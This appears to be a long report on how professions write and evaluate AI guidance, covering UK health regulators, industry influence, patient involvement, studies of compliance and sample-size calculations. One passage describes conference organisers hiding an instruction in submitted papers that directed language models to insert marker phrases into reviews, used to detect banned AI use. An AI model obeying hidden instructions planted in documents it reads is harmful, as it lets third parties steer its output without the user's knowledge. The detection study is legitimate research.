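A person's employer doesn't determine which reading they choose. K also built tools for police and border agencies, but thought that identifying individuals made a system much riskier, and accepted weaker investigations for the sake of protecting human rights. K had an academic background too, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that experience of several settings helps people to question the assumptions of any one of them. A drafting group would benefit from recruiting a few people with similarly varied experience.

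A concern can also go unaddressed after everyone has understood it. Somebody has to notice it, judge it important, have the means to act, and get the result built into the software or its rules. When Do-Ngoc and Carmel asked A, an investigator, whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, A had little to add. D wanted to work closely with the future users of a tool for detecting forced labour, but had no budget for it. L, a developer, thought that ethical questions were the responsibility of whoever applied the technology. A better definition of "fairness" might have helped A, but D needed money and L needed a rule that gave developers a share of the responsibility.

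Fourteen interviews can show that these readings exist, but not how common they are. Five participants were referred by others, and the study relies on participants' accounts of their work, not on observation. Doctors share a code, so they may disagree less among themselves, but a group that writes AI rules for medicine will also include lawyers, software suppliers and patients, who don't share it.

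A group can compare how its members read a principle by giving them the same few cases, such as the stored IP addresses, and having each write down separately what the principle would forbid. This is more useful than an ordinary glossary, which would probably define privacy in words that N and E could both accept. Where the answers differ, the group can write one rule for support services and another for investigators. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also recommend recording trade-offs and rejected alternatives, including data that a team decided not to collect, because nobody can see those decisions in the finished system. A group that hoped to approve a page of principles in an afternoon may need several meetings, and may find that it can't agree on a single text.

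### A legal minimum or an ideal

A rule with only one meaning can still set two different standards. A regulator's lawyer reads a draft with a disciplinary hearing in mind, while a professional college pictures a well-run clinic.

Suppose a college and a regulator share a joint text on AI note-taking software that includes the sentence "Clinicians explain to patients how AI is used in their care." The college means to encourage a good conversation. But a patient's lawyer could read the sentence as a duty, and a doctor who forgot to mention the software during a busy clinic might have to answer a complaint. If the regulator changes the wording to "Clinicians consider explaining", doctors are safer from complaints, but patients lose most of what the college wanted for them.

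A minimum can also narrow what people think about. E's team followed the routine "label it, audit it, validate it", with spot checks for bias and audits of where data came from. Do-Ngoc and Carmel consider these meaningful safeguards, but point out that they address the reliability of the output, not whether anyone should have collected the data. A firm could therefore pass all these checks without considering a quick-exit button.

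The group can avoid much of this by labelling each sentence "must" or "should", as RICS does. The note-taking rule would become two rules, "Clinicians must tell patients before the software records them" and "Clinicians should explain how they check the notes". Where a "must" only repeats the law, the text should name the law so readers know to look again when Parliament changes it. But lawyers then have to check every "must", which is expensive, and some busy readers will skip everything marked "should".

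### Overlapping powers in UK health care

Suppose note-taking software at an English hospital leaves a penicillin allergy out of a patient's record, a doctor signs the record, and a pharmacist dispenses penicillin. At least five bodies might take an interest.

| Body | What it might ask |
|---|---|
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Is the software a medical device, and is it safe enough to sell? |
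| Care Quality Commission | Did the hospital introduce and supervise it safely? |
| General Medical Council | Should the doctor have noticed the omission? |
| General Pharmaceutical Council | Should the pharmacist have asked the patient about allergies? |
| Information Commission | Did the hospital and the supplier handle the recording lawfully? |

All five questions are reasonable, but the bodies could publish conflicting advice on checking AI notes. Each could also assume that another body would deal with the main failure. The boundaries aren't always obvious, even to regulators. The Health Research Authority's *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) calls for more clarity about when work on AI counts as research. A hospital that compares 200 AI-drafted notes with doctors' own may consider this routine quality control, while a research regulator might expect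 an application for approval.

Regulators of individual practitioners have begun to co-ordinate. The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) oversees the ten statutory regulators of health professionals in the UK and social workers in England (*PSA welcomes National AI Commission report*, PSA, 2026). It also accredits registers of practitioners who are not regulated by law, such as counsellors. On 17 September 2026, the PSA, the ten regulators and 28 of these registers published a joint statement of intent.

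The Professional Standards Authority's *Joint Statement of Intent on Supporting the safe, effective and ethical use* (2026) commits its signatories to developing shared principles for the safe, ethical and effective use of AI. Bone (2026), in *Pharmacy regulator among health bodies committing to joint guidance on AI regulations*, reports that these will be "high-level principles". Pharmacists still work under the pharmacy regulator's own standards, and each body will presumably decide most of what the shared principles require in practice. If the principles make professionals responsible for work that AI helped to produce, for example, the pharmacy regulator would still have to decide what a pharmacist checks before dispensing, and the social work regulator what a social worker checks before submitting a report on a family to court.

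The signatories also differ in what they can do to someone who ignores a principle. A statutory regulator can stop a nurse from practising. An accredited register can remove a counsellor, who may still be free to work without its approval. So even if a joint text promises a nurse's patient and a counsellor's client the same thing, it can't make that promise equally enforceable. The Professional Standards Authority's *Standards for Regulators and Accredited Registers* (2026) applies one set of standards to regulators and registers because the public should expect the same protection from each, while acknowledging that their powers differ.

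The Professional Standards Authority wanted professional regulators to wait for the national commission on AI in health care to complete its wider review before going far. Its staff described professional regulation as "a fragmented system" and thought that moving ahead of the commission would be counterproductive. The MHRA set up the commission in September 2025 as an advisory body without legal powers, according to its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. Two practising doctors, Alastair Denniston and Henrietta Hughes, led it.

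The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the existing rules were sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who are content with the rules have less reason to reply, so the true share may be lower. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission, in its report of 10 September 2026, concluded that regulation should be more proportionate, cover a product's whole life and extend across the system. Older rules suited products that changed little after a single assessment, but an AI product may change quickly and perform differently in another hospital. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*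 lists continuous monitoring, public access to safety information and tougher powers among the recommendations. The government published a response on 6 October.

The joint statement came a week after the commission's report. Waiting for the commission probably saved the professional bodies from having to rewrite their principles, but doctors were already using note-taking software in the meantime. Practitioners had asked for clear and consistent regulation across developers, health care providers and professionals in IPEM's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a joint statement from three professional and scientific bodies.

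Smaller groups of regulators have moved faster. In February 2026, several health regulators published principles on AI in professional education. According to the General Chiropractic Council's *GCC issues joint statement on use of artificial intelligence*, the aim was to help course providers, particularly those who need approval from more than one regulator. Outside health care, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF, 2026), which brings together the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, published a joint letter in November on personal AI agents. The letter sets out what the four regulators expect of firms that sell these agents, so a firm has one text to read before it launches a product.

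Before drafting, a group can list the likely failures and name one body to lead on each. In the penicillin case, the MHRA might receive every report of missing allergies and pass on those that concern a doctor or a pharmacist. The other bodies would then depend on the MHRA to recognise professional failings, and each would have to explain to its board why another organisation was handling its cases.

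### Cross-industry principles and the capacity to apply them

The UK's health regulators also work under a national policy for AI in every industry. In 2023, the government announced five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

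The government asked existing regulators to apply these principles within their own fields, using the powers they already had, rather than putting the principles into law. For example, the financial regulator would decide what fairness requires of a mortgage lender, and the MHRA would decide what safety requires of a diagnostic tool. Later guidance encouraged regulators to write joint guidance where their remits overlapped.

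Regulators can apply the principles without adding AI rules. Maddock-Jones reports in *FCA: No plans for 'extra' AI regulations* that the Financial Conduct Authority intends to rely on its existing framework, partly because the technology changes so quickly. The technology and business secretaries have since asked 19 regulators for more explicit plans. Under their letter, included in DSIT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, each regulator has to publish a plan for supporting safe innovation and report on its progress every year. The ministers also asked for guidance on how existing rules apply to uses of AI, according to MLex's *UK data, competition, financial watchdogs asked to publish AI guidance* (2026).

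This arrangement leaves the details to people who know the field, but it works only if they have time for it. In *Governance of AI*, a parliamentary committee had already identified powers, co-ordination and resources as the three things that would decide whether regulators could succeed.

The evidence on regulators' resources is discouraging. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that the Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair described to Parliament as equivalent to a 35% cut. On that estimate, the budget now buys what about £11 million would have bought in 2012. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that several regulators considered resources a greater obstacle than legal powers. Regulators have an interest in asking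 for money, but 14 years of inflation have reduced the value of a fixed budget, and these bodies have taken on AI in addition to their earlier work.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, criticises the arrangement more broadly in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but none co-ordinates the others, so people who are harmed can have nowhere to seek redress. The committee wants an AI Bill and a new regulator. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry, reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government's deadline for replying passed without any commitments.

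A new regulator could notice when the same faulty model causes problems in hospitals and banks. It would also compete with existing regulators for the few people who understand both AI and regulation. Unless the law allowed it to settle disputes between the others, it would add a sixth body to the five already concerned with the missing allergy. A profession can't wait for Parliament to decide whether to create a new regulator, but it can ask each existing one who will answer members' questions about a joint text and how many hours a week that person has for it.

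### Candour and enforcement

The people who know most about AI's failures have often been involved in one recently. Suppose a family doctor on a drafting group signed 30 AI-drafted notes last month without reading them, because the clinic was running an hour late. The group needs to hear about this, because a rule that doctors must read every note will fail on similar days. But the doctor may not mention it with a representative of their regulator in the room.

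The doctor will probably say nothing, or describe what "some colleagues" do. A regulator can easily mistake the silence for a sign of good practice. If every example in the minutes comes from another hospital or from abroad, members are probably withholding their own.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel took this problem seriously. They interviewed people individually, partly because some experiences are hard to discuss in a group. Because the field is small, they also identified interviewees by letters and withheld details of their projects. One interviewee, E, might have described privacy quite differently in front of a data protection regulator.

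An informal promise of confidentiality is not enough, because the official who makes it may have a legal duty to act on what she hears. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) offers stronger protection, since it investigates to learn rather than to assign blame, and the law restricts the disclosure of what people tell its investigators. A drafting group has no such legal protection, but it can ask a university to collect accounts, remove the names and report only the patterns. A finding such as "Eleven of 40 doctors had signed notes unread, mostly in late clinics" would give the group the information it needs. Before collecting accounts, the university should explain the exceptions to confidentiality, such as an immediate danger to a patient.

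This costs money, and a regulator loses the chance to question the 11 doctors. Patients might reasonably object that the profession is protecting its own members. A cheaper method is to discuss cases that involve nobody present. At a workshop held by the Professional Standards Authority (PSA) and the University of Bristol in February 2026, participants worked through real-world scenarios, according to the PSA's organisers. A doctor can explain why somebody in a scenario might skip the notes without admitting to doing so, although the group then learns less about how often it happens.

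### Influence of the largest firms

A large technology company can send a lawyer and an engineer to every meeting, while a start-up with ten employees may send nobody. The large company also has information the group needs, such as how often its model changes. Its influence can therefore grow without anyone behaving badly, because its staff write the first draft and answer the technical questions.

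The UK's national commission included experts from Google and Microsoft, according to Digital Health's *Commission launched to help accelerate NHS use of AI* (2025). After the commission published its evidence, the trade association techUK told members that industry's priorities were "well represented" in it. That doesn't show improper influence, since hospitals may have shared some of those priorities. The commission published its members' declarations of interest with its report, so readers can compare its recommendations with those interests.

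Influence over a draft is hardest to see when it leads to omissions. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that large AI developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and less ability to find the risks. A rule that "the clinician remains responsible for every output" places no duty on the developer, however strict it sounds. If a draft contains ten duties for practitioners and none for suppliers, the group should ask why.

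In the United States, a similar worry led to a public dispute over the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit that develops voluntary guidance and testing methods for AI in health care. Its founders came from institutions such as Duke University and the Mayo Clinic, and its members include large technology companies as well as hospitals and start-ups. The coalition backed a network of "assurance laboratories" that would test AI products for hospitals.

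Critics, including Republican members of Congress, saw a conflict of interest. Big hospital systems and technology companies develop AI products, so they could be setting or running the tests that their smaller competitors had to pass. More fundamentally, the critics feared that a private group could become a regulator in practice without answering to voters or courts. Senior officials at the US health department later made clear that the coalition did not speak for the government.

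The coalition's defenders reply that it has no legal power and that hospitals need help now. A product may work at the hospital that developed it and fail at a town hospital with older equipment and different patients, and many hospitals can't test for this themselves. Supporters also say that the coalition is open to all. Michael Pencina of Duke, one of the coalition's founders, says in Datatechvibe's *Researchers Outline AI-Related Clinical Competencies* that everyone from physicians and programmers to manufacturers and patients must be able to contribute.

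Open membership is only a partial answer, because joining a group costs much less than taking part in its work. Hospitals might also refuse to buy a product without a laboratory's report. A $50,000 test would take 10% of the yearly sales of a start-up that sells $500,000 worth of software, but 0.001% for a company that sells $5 billion. Even an honest, well-designed test could therefore drive the start-up out of the market. These criticisms don't remove the need for testing, because a rural hospital with no laboratory to turn to would have to rely on the supplier's own figures.

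A fairer arrangement would let companies explain their systems and comment on drafts, but not vote on tests that they or their competitors must pass. Laboratories could charge small firms less, and should not test products in which their owners have a stake. The government would probably have to make up the lost fees, and companies that lose their vote may share less of what they know. The same separation between advising and voting would have suited the American banking framework, which financial firms helped to write.

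### Scarce expert time

The national commission planned to meet monthly from October 2025 to May 2026, according to MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2025). It also had four expert working groups, as HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) notes. The MHRA held further discussions with more than 30 organisations and 117 clinicians and other representatives of the health system, according to its *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026). A national agency can organise consultation on this scale, but a register of a few thousand therapists may have only one person for policy, who also answers complaints.

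If each of the 38 regulators and registers sends one person to a two-hour meeting every month for a year, the meetings will take 912 hours of staff time, or about 120 working days, not counting time spent reading drafts. Small bodies will start to miss meetings, and the text will come to reflect the professions that can spare the staff, with many examples from nursing and none from hypnotherapy.

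Time affected the quality of the anti-trafficking tools too. B's team had the "luxury of time" at a research institute, so it could do fieldwork and revise its tool. F described tools that stopped when staff left. A joint framework can stop in the same way if one enthusiastic official wrote most of it and then changes jobs.

A small drafting team can write the common part while the other bodies check only how it applies to their own professions. Five people who meet weekly for three months would spend about 130 hours in meetings, and each of the other 33 bodies might spend a day testing the draft on its own cases. This saves a lot of time, but bodies outside the team have to accept wording they didn't choose. The team should therefore include at least one small register, and the larger bodies should pay for its representative's time.

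### Patients and clients who are not there

Regulators and practitioners can write a text that suits both groups but ignores the people it is supposed to protect. These people are often hard to consult. A seriously ill patient may not have the strength for a meeting, and a trafficking survivor may be in danger if the wrong person learns where the meeting is. Organisations may also have little financial reason to ask them. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's participants said that the customer of a non-profit project is its donor, not the person it helps.

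Few of the 14 participants described working directly with affected people. Participant C regretted not finding better ways to involve survivors, and participant F asked how anyone could know that a tool worked without hearing from them. Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not interview survivors or exploited workers either, a limit they acknowledge.

Professionals who care a great deal can still guess wrongly about what people need. B's team was designing a tool to screen workers for exploitation, and frontline practitioners wanted it to store photographs to tell apart workers with similar names. The developers refused because they thought the risk of harm was too great. They were probably right, but both sides were speaking for the workers. In another project, K objected to a classification of vulnerable people that gave priority only to women and children, because a man could never count as highly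 vulnerable under it. A group that invites one "typical" survivor could repeat that mistake.

Health regulators have done better than many groups at involving patients and the public. The Professional Standards Authority's *Who is responsible?* (2026) describes the Bristol workshop, where patients, members of the public and regulators discussed who would be responsible if a professional followed a bad AI recommendation and harmed someone. In adult social care, a project at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI spent 12 months on the responsible use of generative AI. According to Care Talk, more than 50 people and organisations contributed, including people who had received care.

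Patients should join while the group is still choosing which problems to address, because by the consultation stage they can usually only comment on the proposed answers. A doctor might define a bad AI note as one with a clinical error, and a patient might add one that calls her "non-compliant" when she couldn't afford the bus fare to the clinic. The group should pay patients as it pays other experts, and tell them which of their suggestions it rejected and why. People at risk may need private interviews and trained support, which can cost more than the rest of the consultation. A few patients can't represent everyone who uses a hospital, so the group should also test the draft on others before publishing it.

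### What to settle before drafting

A regulator can also bring practitioners together to write guidance. On 24 November 2026, a working group convened by The Pensions Regulator launched a practical guide to AI for pension trustees, who look after a scheme's money on behalf of its members, and for others in the industry. Professional Pensions' *TPR-convened working group sets out practical guide to AI for trustees* (2026) describes it as a "dynamic resource" that collects practical information in one place. A guide like this suits a field where many trustees need help before anyone is ready to write binding rules. It also makes four choices important, which any group should settle before it argues about wording.

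A shared framework should first make its own status clear. Suppose a pension scheme's trustees use a chatbot that tells a member she can retire at 60 when the scheme's rules say 65. A voluntary guide had suggested testing the chatbot on old enquiries, but the trustees didn't. They need to know whether the regulator will hold this against them. A guide carries some of the regulator's authority if the regulator convened the people who wrote it, so its first page should state whether trustees must follow it, must explain any departure from it, or may ignore it.

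A framework's status can also change later. In October 2026, the Institute for Ethics in AI announced that material from its social care project had become part of official government guidance. This was a success for the project, but a care home that had helped write friendly advice might have been more cautious if it had been writing for an inspector. Contributors should agree at the start what happens if the government wants to adopt their text, including whether they can revise it first.

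The group also has to decide who signs and what a signature means. Even the number of signatories can be unclear. HCPC (2026), the regulator of professions such as physiotherapy and paramedicine, attributes the joint statement on education to five regulators, while General Optical Council's *Joint statement AI in education* mentions "five other healthcare regulators", which makes six with the Council itself. A dated list of signatories would prevent such confusion. It should separate the bodies that will apply the text to their members from those that only support it, such as trade associations endorsing a disciplinary rule they have no power to enforce.

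Someone must have the power to change the shared framework. A regularly updated guide can keep up with new software, but a trustee who followed it in June must be able to prove what it said in June, so the publisher should keep every dated version. A small editorial group could correct facts and add examples on its own, while new requirements would go to all the signatories for approval. If 38 bodies have to approve each change unanimously, one council that meets twice a year can delay it for six months. A two-thirds vote is faster, but outvoted bodies would need a way to withdraw their names.

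Finally, someone has to be responsible for interpreting the text. A trustee may ask whether software that summarises meeting minutes counts as AI under the guide. If the trade association's helpline says no and the regulator later says yes, the trustee has followed bad advice in good faith. The signatories can name one panel to answer such questions, publish its answers without naming who asked, and have the regulator state in advance that it won't penalise anyone for relying on them. A regulator that hesitates to make this commitment could instead reserve the right to overrule an answer, provided that the new reading applies only to what trustees do afterwards.

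## Checking whether the guidance changes practice

A professional body that has published AI guidance can measure whether members know about it, follow it and make different decisions because of it, and whether fewer clients come to harm. The table applies these four measures to a rule that surveyors must read the break clause in the original lease whenever AI has summarised it.

| What to measure | How to measure it | How the result can mislead |
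|---|---|---|
| Members know the rule | Ask them what it requires | A surveyor can describe the rule and never apply it |
| Members follow it | Compare their files with the rule | A surveyor can record a check without reading the lease |
| Decisions change | Give them a summary that omits a break clause, and see who corrects it | Surveyors may take more care in a test than on a busy day |
| Harm falls | Count seriously wrong valuations | Such errors are rare, and better software could also reduce them |

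Measurement gets harder and more expensive further down the table, and most research has stayed near the top.

### What 161 studies found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It reviews 161 studies of people working on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. Researchers conducted interviews in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. They used surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. Only three studies observed and questioned people as they worked, and only two ran controlled experiments.

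The review describes some progress. In the earlier studies, developers who tested a system for fairness mostly did so on their own initiative or after a public incident. Since 2023, more of them have had established procedures and specialist colleagues, and some have performance targets that include good documentation.

More than 100 papers reported that responsible AI guidance, policies or tools were too abstract to apply to real projects. In one survey of over 1,000 executives in the United States and Europe, organisations struggled to use large technology companies' guidelines, largely because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of development. Teams in finance had to work with legal definitions of discrimination specific to their field and with limits on collecting demographic data. Teams in health care wanted tools that took account of clinical guidelines.

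Nineteen papers proposed something made for a particular use, field or stage of development. In one, researchers worked with ten practitioners to design Farsight, a tool that helps people spot possible harms while building a prototype on a language model. Most of these papers focused on stages of development, and Deng and colleagues consider research on field-specific tools limited.

Companies that wanted help from domain experts ran into three obstacles:

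- **Cost.** Good experts are expensive, and some attempts to involve them in evaluating models failed because the budget was too small.
- **Time.** Doctors and pharmacists could seldom attend several sessions, and their schedules didn't match the developers' deadlines.
- **Data.** Every study that focused on health care described developers who had difficulty sharing internal data with clinicians because of privacy and compliance rules. A clinician may therefore have to judge a tool without seeing the cases in which it failed.

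An older survey found the same unmet demand. *Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 54 AI practitioners, and 91% thought it very important to design AI products ethically. Only 13% had used ethical design specifications, but 28% said they would find them useful.

This is strong evidence that people want tailored guidance, but it doesn't show that such guidance works better. Someone who finds a general guideline too abstract may also ignore a specific one for lack of time, and more than 120 of the 161 papers mentioned that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work. About as many mentioned a lack of knowledge. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. A guide that named the right measure would prevent this, but it wouldn't give overworked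 teams more time.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to give general guidance to some teams and tailored guidance to others, then compare their work. Only two of the 161 studies were controlled experiments, which is too few to settle the question, whatever they compared.

The review also leaves out studies that dealt only with people who use AI, so it covers the developers of a valuation tool better than the surveyors who rely on it. Most of the studies examined older predictive systems, and only nine included participants from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft Research. All the reviewers had published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they know the field well but were partly assessing their own work.

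### Inside two companies

*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened to one set of principles inside a single organisation, something that interviews spread over many firms can't show. The organisation was LVMH, a luxury goods group whose charter of AI principles formally applied to all of its more than 50 largely independent business units. Between June 2024 and May 2025, a team from Stanford University and LVMH used interviews, written answers and internal documents to assess AI systems that the group had developed itself.

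They found four patterns. Business units interpreted the charter in their own ways, and its influence depended heavily on personal relationships and local enthusiasts. Teams had tools for measuring fairness and explaining models but often couldn't connect them to the charter, so some measured fairness and others looked only at performance. Practice also varied with the region and the type of work. Finally, responsibility for risks was scattered, and there was often no single route for raising concerns about a high-risk project. Units also rarely shared what they learned from past problems.

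LVMH already had principles and tools, but teams needed someone to decide which measure suited which use, and often nobody did. A profession's rules could settle this for a valuation tool but would help less with software that recommends handbags.

The assessors had no access to code or system data, so they couldn't check whether the units that measured fairness had fairer systems. They presented the work to staff as a learning exercise because people become defensive in an audit. This probably made the answers more candid, but five of the nine researchers worked for the company. The assessors recommend minimum standards for the whole group, central tools and advice, and local decisions about how to apply them, but did not test whether this arrangement improves on the old one.

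*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) reports a much smaller study at a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer. The experts were the company's own staff, who understood the software and how the team worked.

The researchers drew 14 requirements from the EU AI Act and presented them to eight employees in a 90-minute workshop in November 2025. Working in three groups, the employees noted what they already did, suggested ways to comply, and then agreed on how much effort each would take and how much good it would do.

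Some requirements matched what the developers already wanted. For example, the Act requires automatic logs, and the team needed a way to trace errors that customers reported, so it installed one monitoring tool for both. Other requirements took almost no work. A check confirmed that the product already made clear to users that they were dealing with AI, so the team only had to document this. The developers had little enthusiasm for the rest. They said technical documentation had "negligible" benefits beyond compliance, and rated formal risk management as high-effort and low-impact.

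Some participants changed their attitude, including one who began to see governance less as a "necessary evil". But seven of the eight still agreed afterwards that it competed with product improvements for time. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos tracked the work for only eight weeks at one company, with no comparison group. The employees also knew that a colleague was studying them.

Rule-writers can still use this pattern. The developers cared about requirements that helped users or themselves, but tended to treat those that served auditors as box-ticking. Surveyors have an obvious reason to read a break clause, since missing it makes their valuation wrong. The benefit of a quarterly risk register is harder for them to see, so a professional body that requires one should explain how it uses the entries.

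### Knowing a rule and following it

Surveys of lawyers mostly cover the first two rows of the table. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) cites an industry survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals, in which 43% said their firm had no formal AI policy and no plans for one. Only 9% said their firm had a written policy that it enforced, and 54% said their firm offered no training on responsible AI use and didn't plan to.

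In Australia, the Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner (2026) found that lawyers' awareness of guidance from courts and regulators was comparatively low. This matters most for lawyers employed outside traditional practices, such as in a company's legal department, because those who know only their employer's AI rules may not notice if the rules conflict with their professional duties.

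People don't always report their own compliance accurately, and a partner who says the firm enforces its policy may never have heard of a breach. Academic publishing offers a better test because anyone can inspect the finished work. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, and nearly all of these policies required authors to disclose their use of AI. AI-assisted writing grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

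That comparison is weaker evidence against the policies than the title suggests, because most of them allow authors to use AI. Disclosure is a fairer test, and its results are worse. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, when about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Two-thirds of the disclosures came from journals with a policy. That is roughly the share one would expect if the policies had no effect, assuming these journals made up about 70% of this sample too.

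He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so they counted a journal that had published its rules a month earlier the same as one that had enforced them for two years. The effects of recent policies may not have shown up yet.

The organisers of ICML, a major machine-learning conference, measured compliance directly. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how they hid an instruction in every submitted paper. Human readers wouldn't see it, but it directed language models to include two phrases in their review, which the organisers had picked at random from a list of 170,000. The organisers then looked for the phrases in reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI, and checked each match by hand. They caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference.

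The true number of violations is probably higher, because the method mainly catches reviewers who give the whole paper to a model and copy the answer, and some models did not follow the instruction in tests. The 1% is also a share of all the conference's reviews, including those by people allowed to use AI, so the rate among reviewers who had promised not to use it must be higher. The organisers applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept it. A questionnaire would probably have missed most of these breaches.

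### Changed decisions and reduced harm

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment on whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, changes decisions. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas. In one, the participant could copy a company's data onto a personal drive to work at home, or stay late at the office.

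The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to see the ACM code. The others read only that their imaginary employer had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. Leaving out students who had barely looked at the code did not change this result.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect. Only 49 professionals saw the code and 56 did not, so a gap of less than about 20 percentage points on one dilemma could easily be due to chance. The comparison group had also just read a reminder about ethics. The ACM code is a broad text for all computing work, so this result is weak evidence about whether a precise rule such as "read the break clause" would change practice.

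One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to cheat in emissions tests. None of the nineteen students who recognised the story was willing to write the cheating software, but some of the other students were. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the story changed anyone's mind. A bar association could run a simple test of whether such stories change behaviour by adding the case of a suspended lawyer to half the copies of its AI guidance and giving both groups the same draft brief to check.

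Evidence on harm is scarcer still, even among auditors, whose job is to check. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, covers the automated tools that audit firms use to assess risks and gather evidence. According to Scottish Financial News' *FRC*, the regulator found that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how these tools affected audit quality. They mainly tracked how much staff used them.

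Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025) quotes Emily Jefferis, KPMG UK's head of audit quality, who called the impact on quality "a subjective matter". She added that the firm carefully monitored adoption and aimed to give every auditor AI. Judgements of quality do vary, but a firm could ask two experienced auditors to re-examine the same 50 files without telling them which involved AI. If the two agreed on most of the serious errors, the firm would have a usable measure of quality.

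### Whether there is a gap to close

Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, found that people at three start-ups worked on principles and practice together, going back and forth between them as their values changed. They object to the common image of a gap between principles and practice that toolkits and guidelines are supposed to bridge. They consider it misleading because it treats the two as separate and unchanging, and assumes that people move in a straight line from one to the other. If they are right, measuring how far practice falls short of a fixed principle misses much of what responsible organisations do.

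Their description fits a regulated profession less well than a start-up that can revise its own principles when work gets difficult. A surveyor can't rewrite the professional body's rule because a deadline is close, and the bank that relies on the valuation had no part in the firm's discussions. Whether the surveyor read the break clause is a matter of fact, whichever metaphor researchers prefer.

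Staff at larger organisations also describe a gap between principle and practice. *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025) reports a "discernible gap" from 22 interviews about transparency and explainability at the BBC. Do-Ngoc and Carmel, whose interviews on anti-trafficking tools showed how differently people read the same word, accept that principles and practice shape each other but still identify points where ethical concerns get lost.

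Ruster and Davis do have a point that a breach can show that the rule is wrong. If 30 of 40 surveyors who did not check the original lease explain that the client never supplied it, the professional body should change what clients have to provide before it disciplines anyone. Checkers should therefore record the reason for each breach, and repeat the check after the rule or the software changes.

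### How many reports to check

The surveyors' standard tells firms to check random samples when AI produces many outputs, but leaves the number to them. Suppose 5% of a firm's AI-assisted reports contain a serious error. A randomly chosen report then has a 95% chance of being free of one. The chance that 20 reports are all free of serious errors is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%, so checking 20 reports finds at least one error 64% of the time. To reach 95%, the firm needs a sample of size *n* that satisfies

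0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

It therefore has to check 59 reports.

| Reports checked | Chance of finding an error if 5% have one | Error rate that a clean sample can't rule out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | Up to 26% |
| 20 | 64% | Up to 14% |
| 59 | 95% | Up to 5% |
| 100 | 99% | Up to 3% |
| 299 | Almost 100% | Up to 1% |

Finding no errors in a small sample can give managers too much confidence. As the last column shows, a firm that finds none in 20 reports could still have errors in as many as one in seven of its reports overall.

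These figures assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only 80%, a sample of 20 reveals a problem 56% of the time, and the firm needs 74 reports to reach 95%. The firm also has to draw the sample at random from a complete list, because surveyors who choose their own reports will tend to submit the best ones.

Showing that guidance has reduced errors takes far more reports than finding an error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, a professional body needs about 900 reports from before the change and 900 from after. Few firms produce that many, so several would have to combine their results.

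### Comparing offices that start at different dates

A before-and-after comparison can mislead even with enough reports, because other things change too. State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) put the share of lawyers using AI at 30% in 2024 and 62% in 2026. In a group of 1,000 lawyers with these rates of AI use, if 10% of users made a serious mistake in 2024 and 8% did in 2026, the number of lawyers making mistakes would rise from 30 to about 50, even though the users had become more careful.

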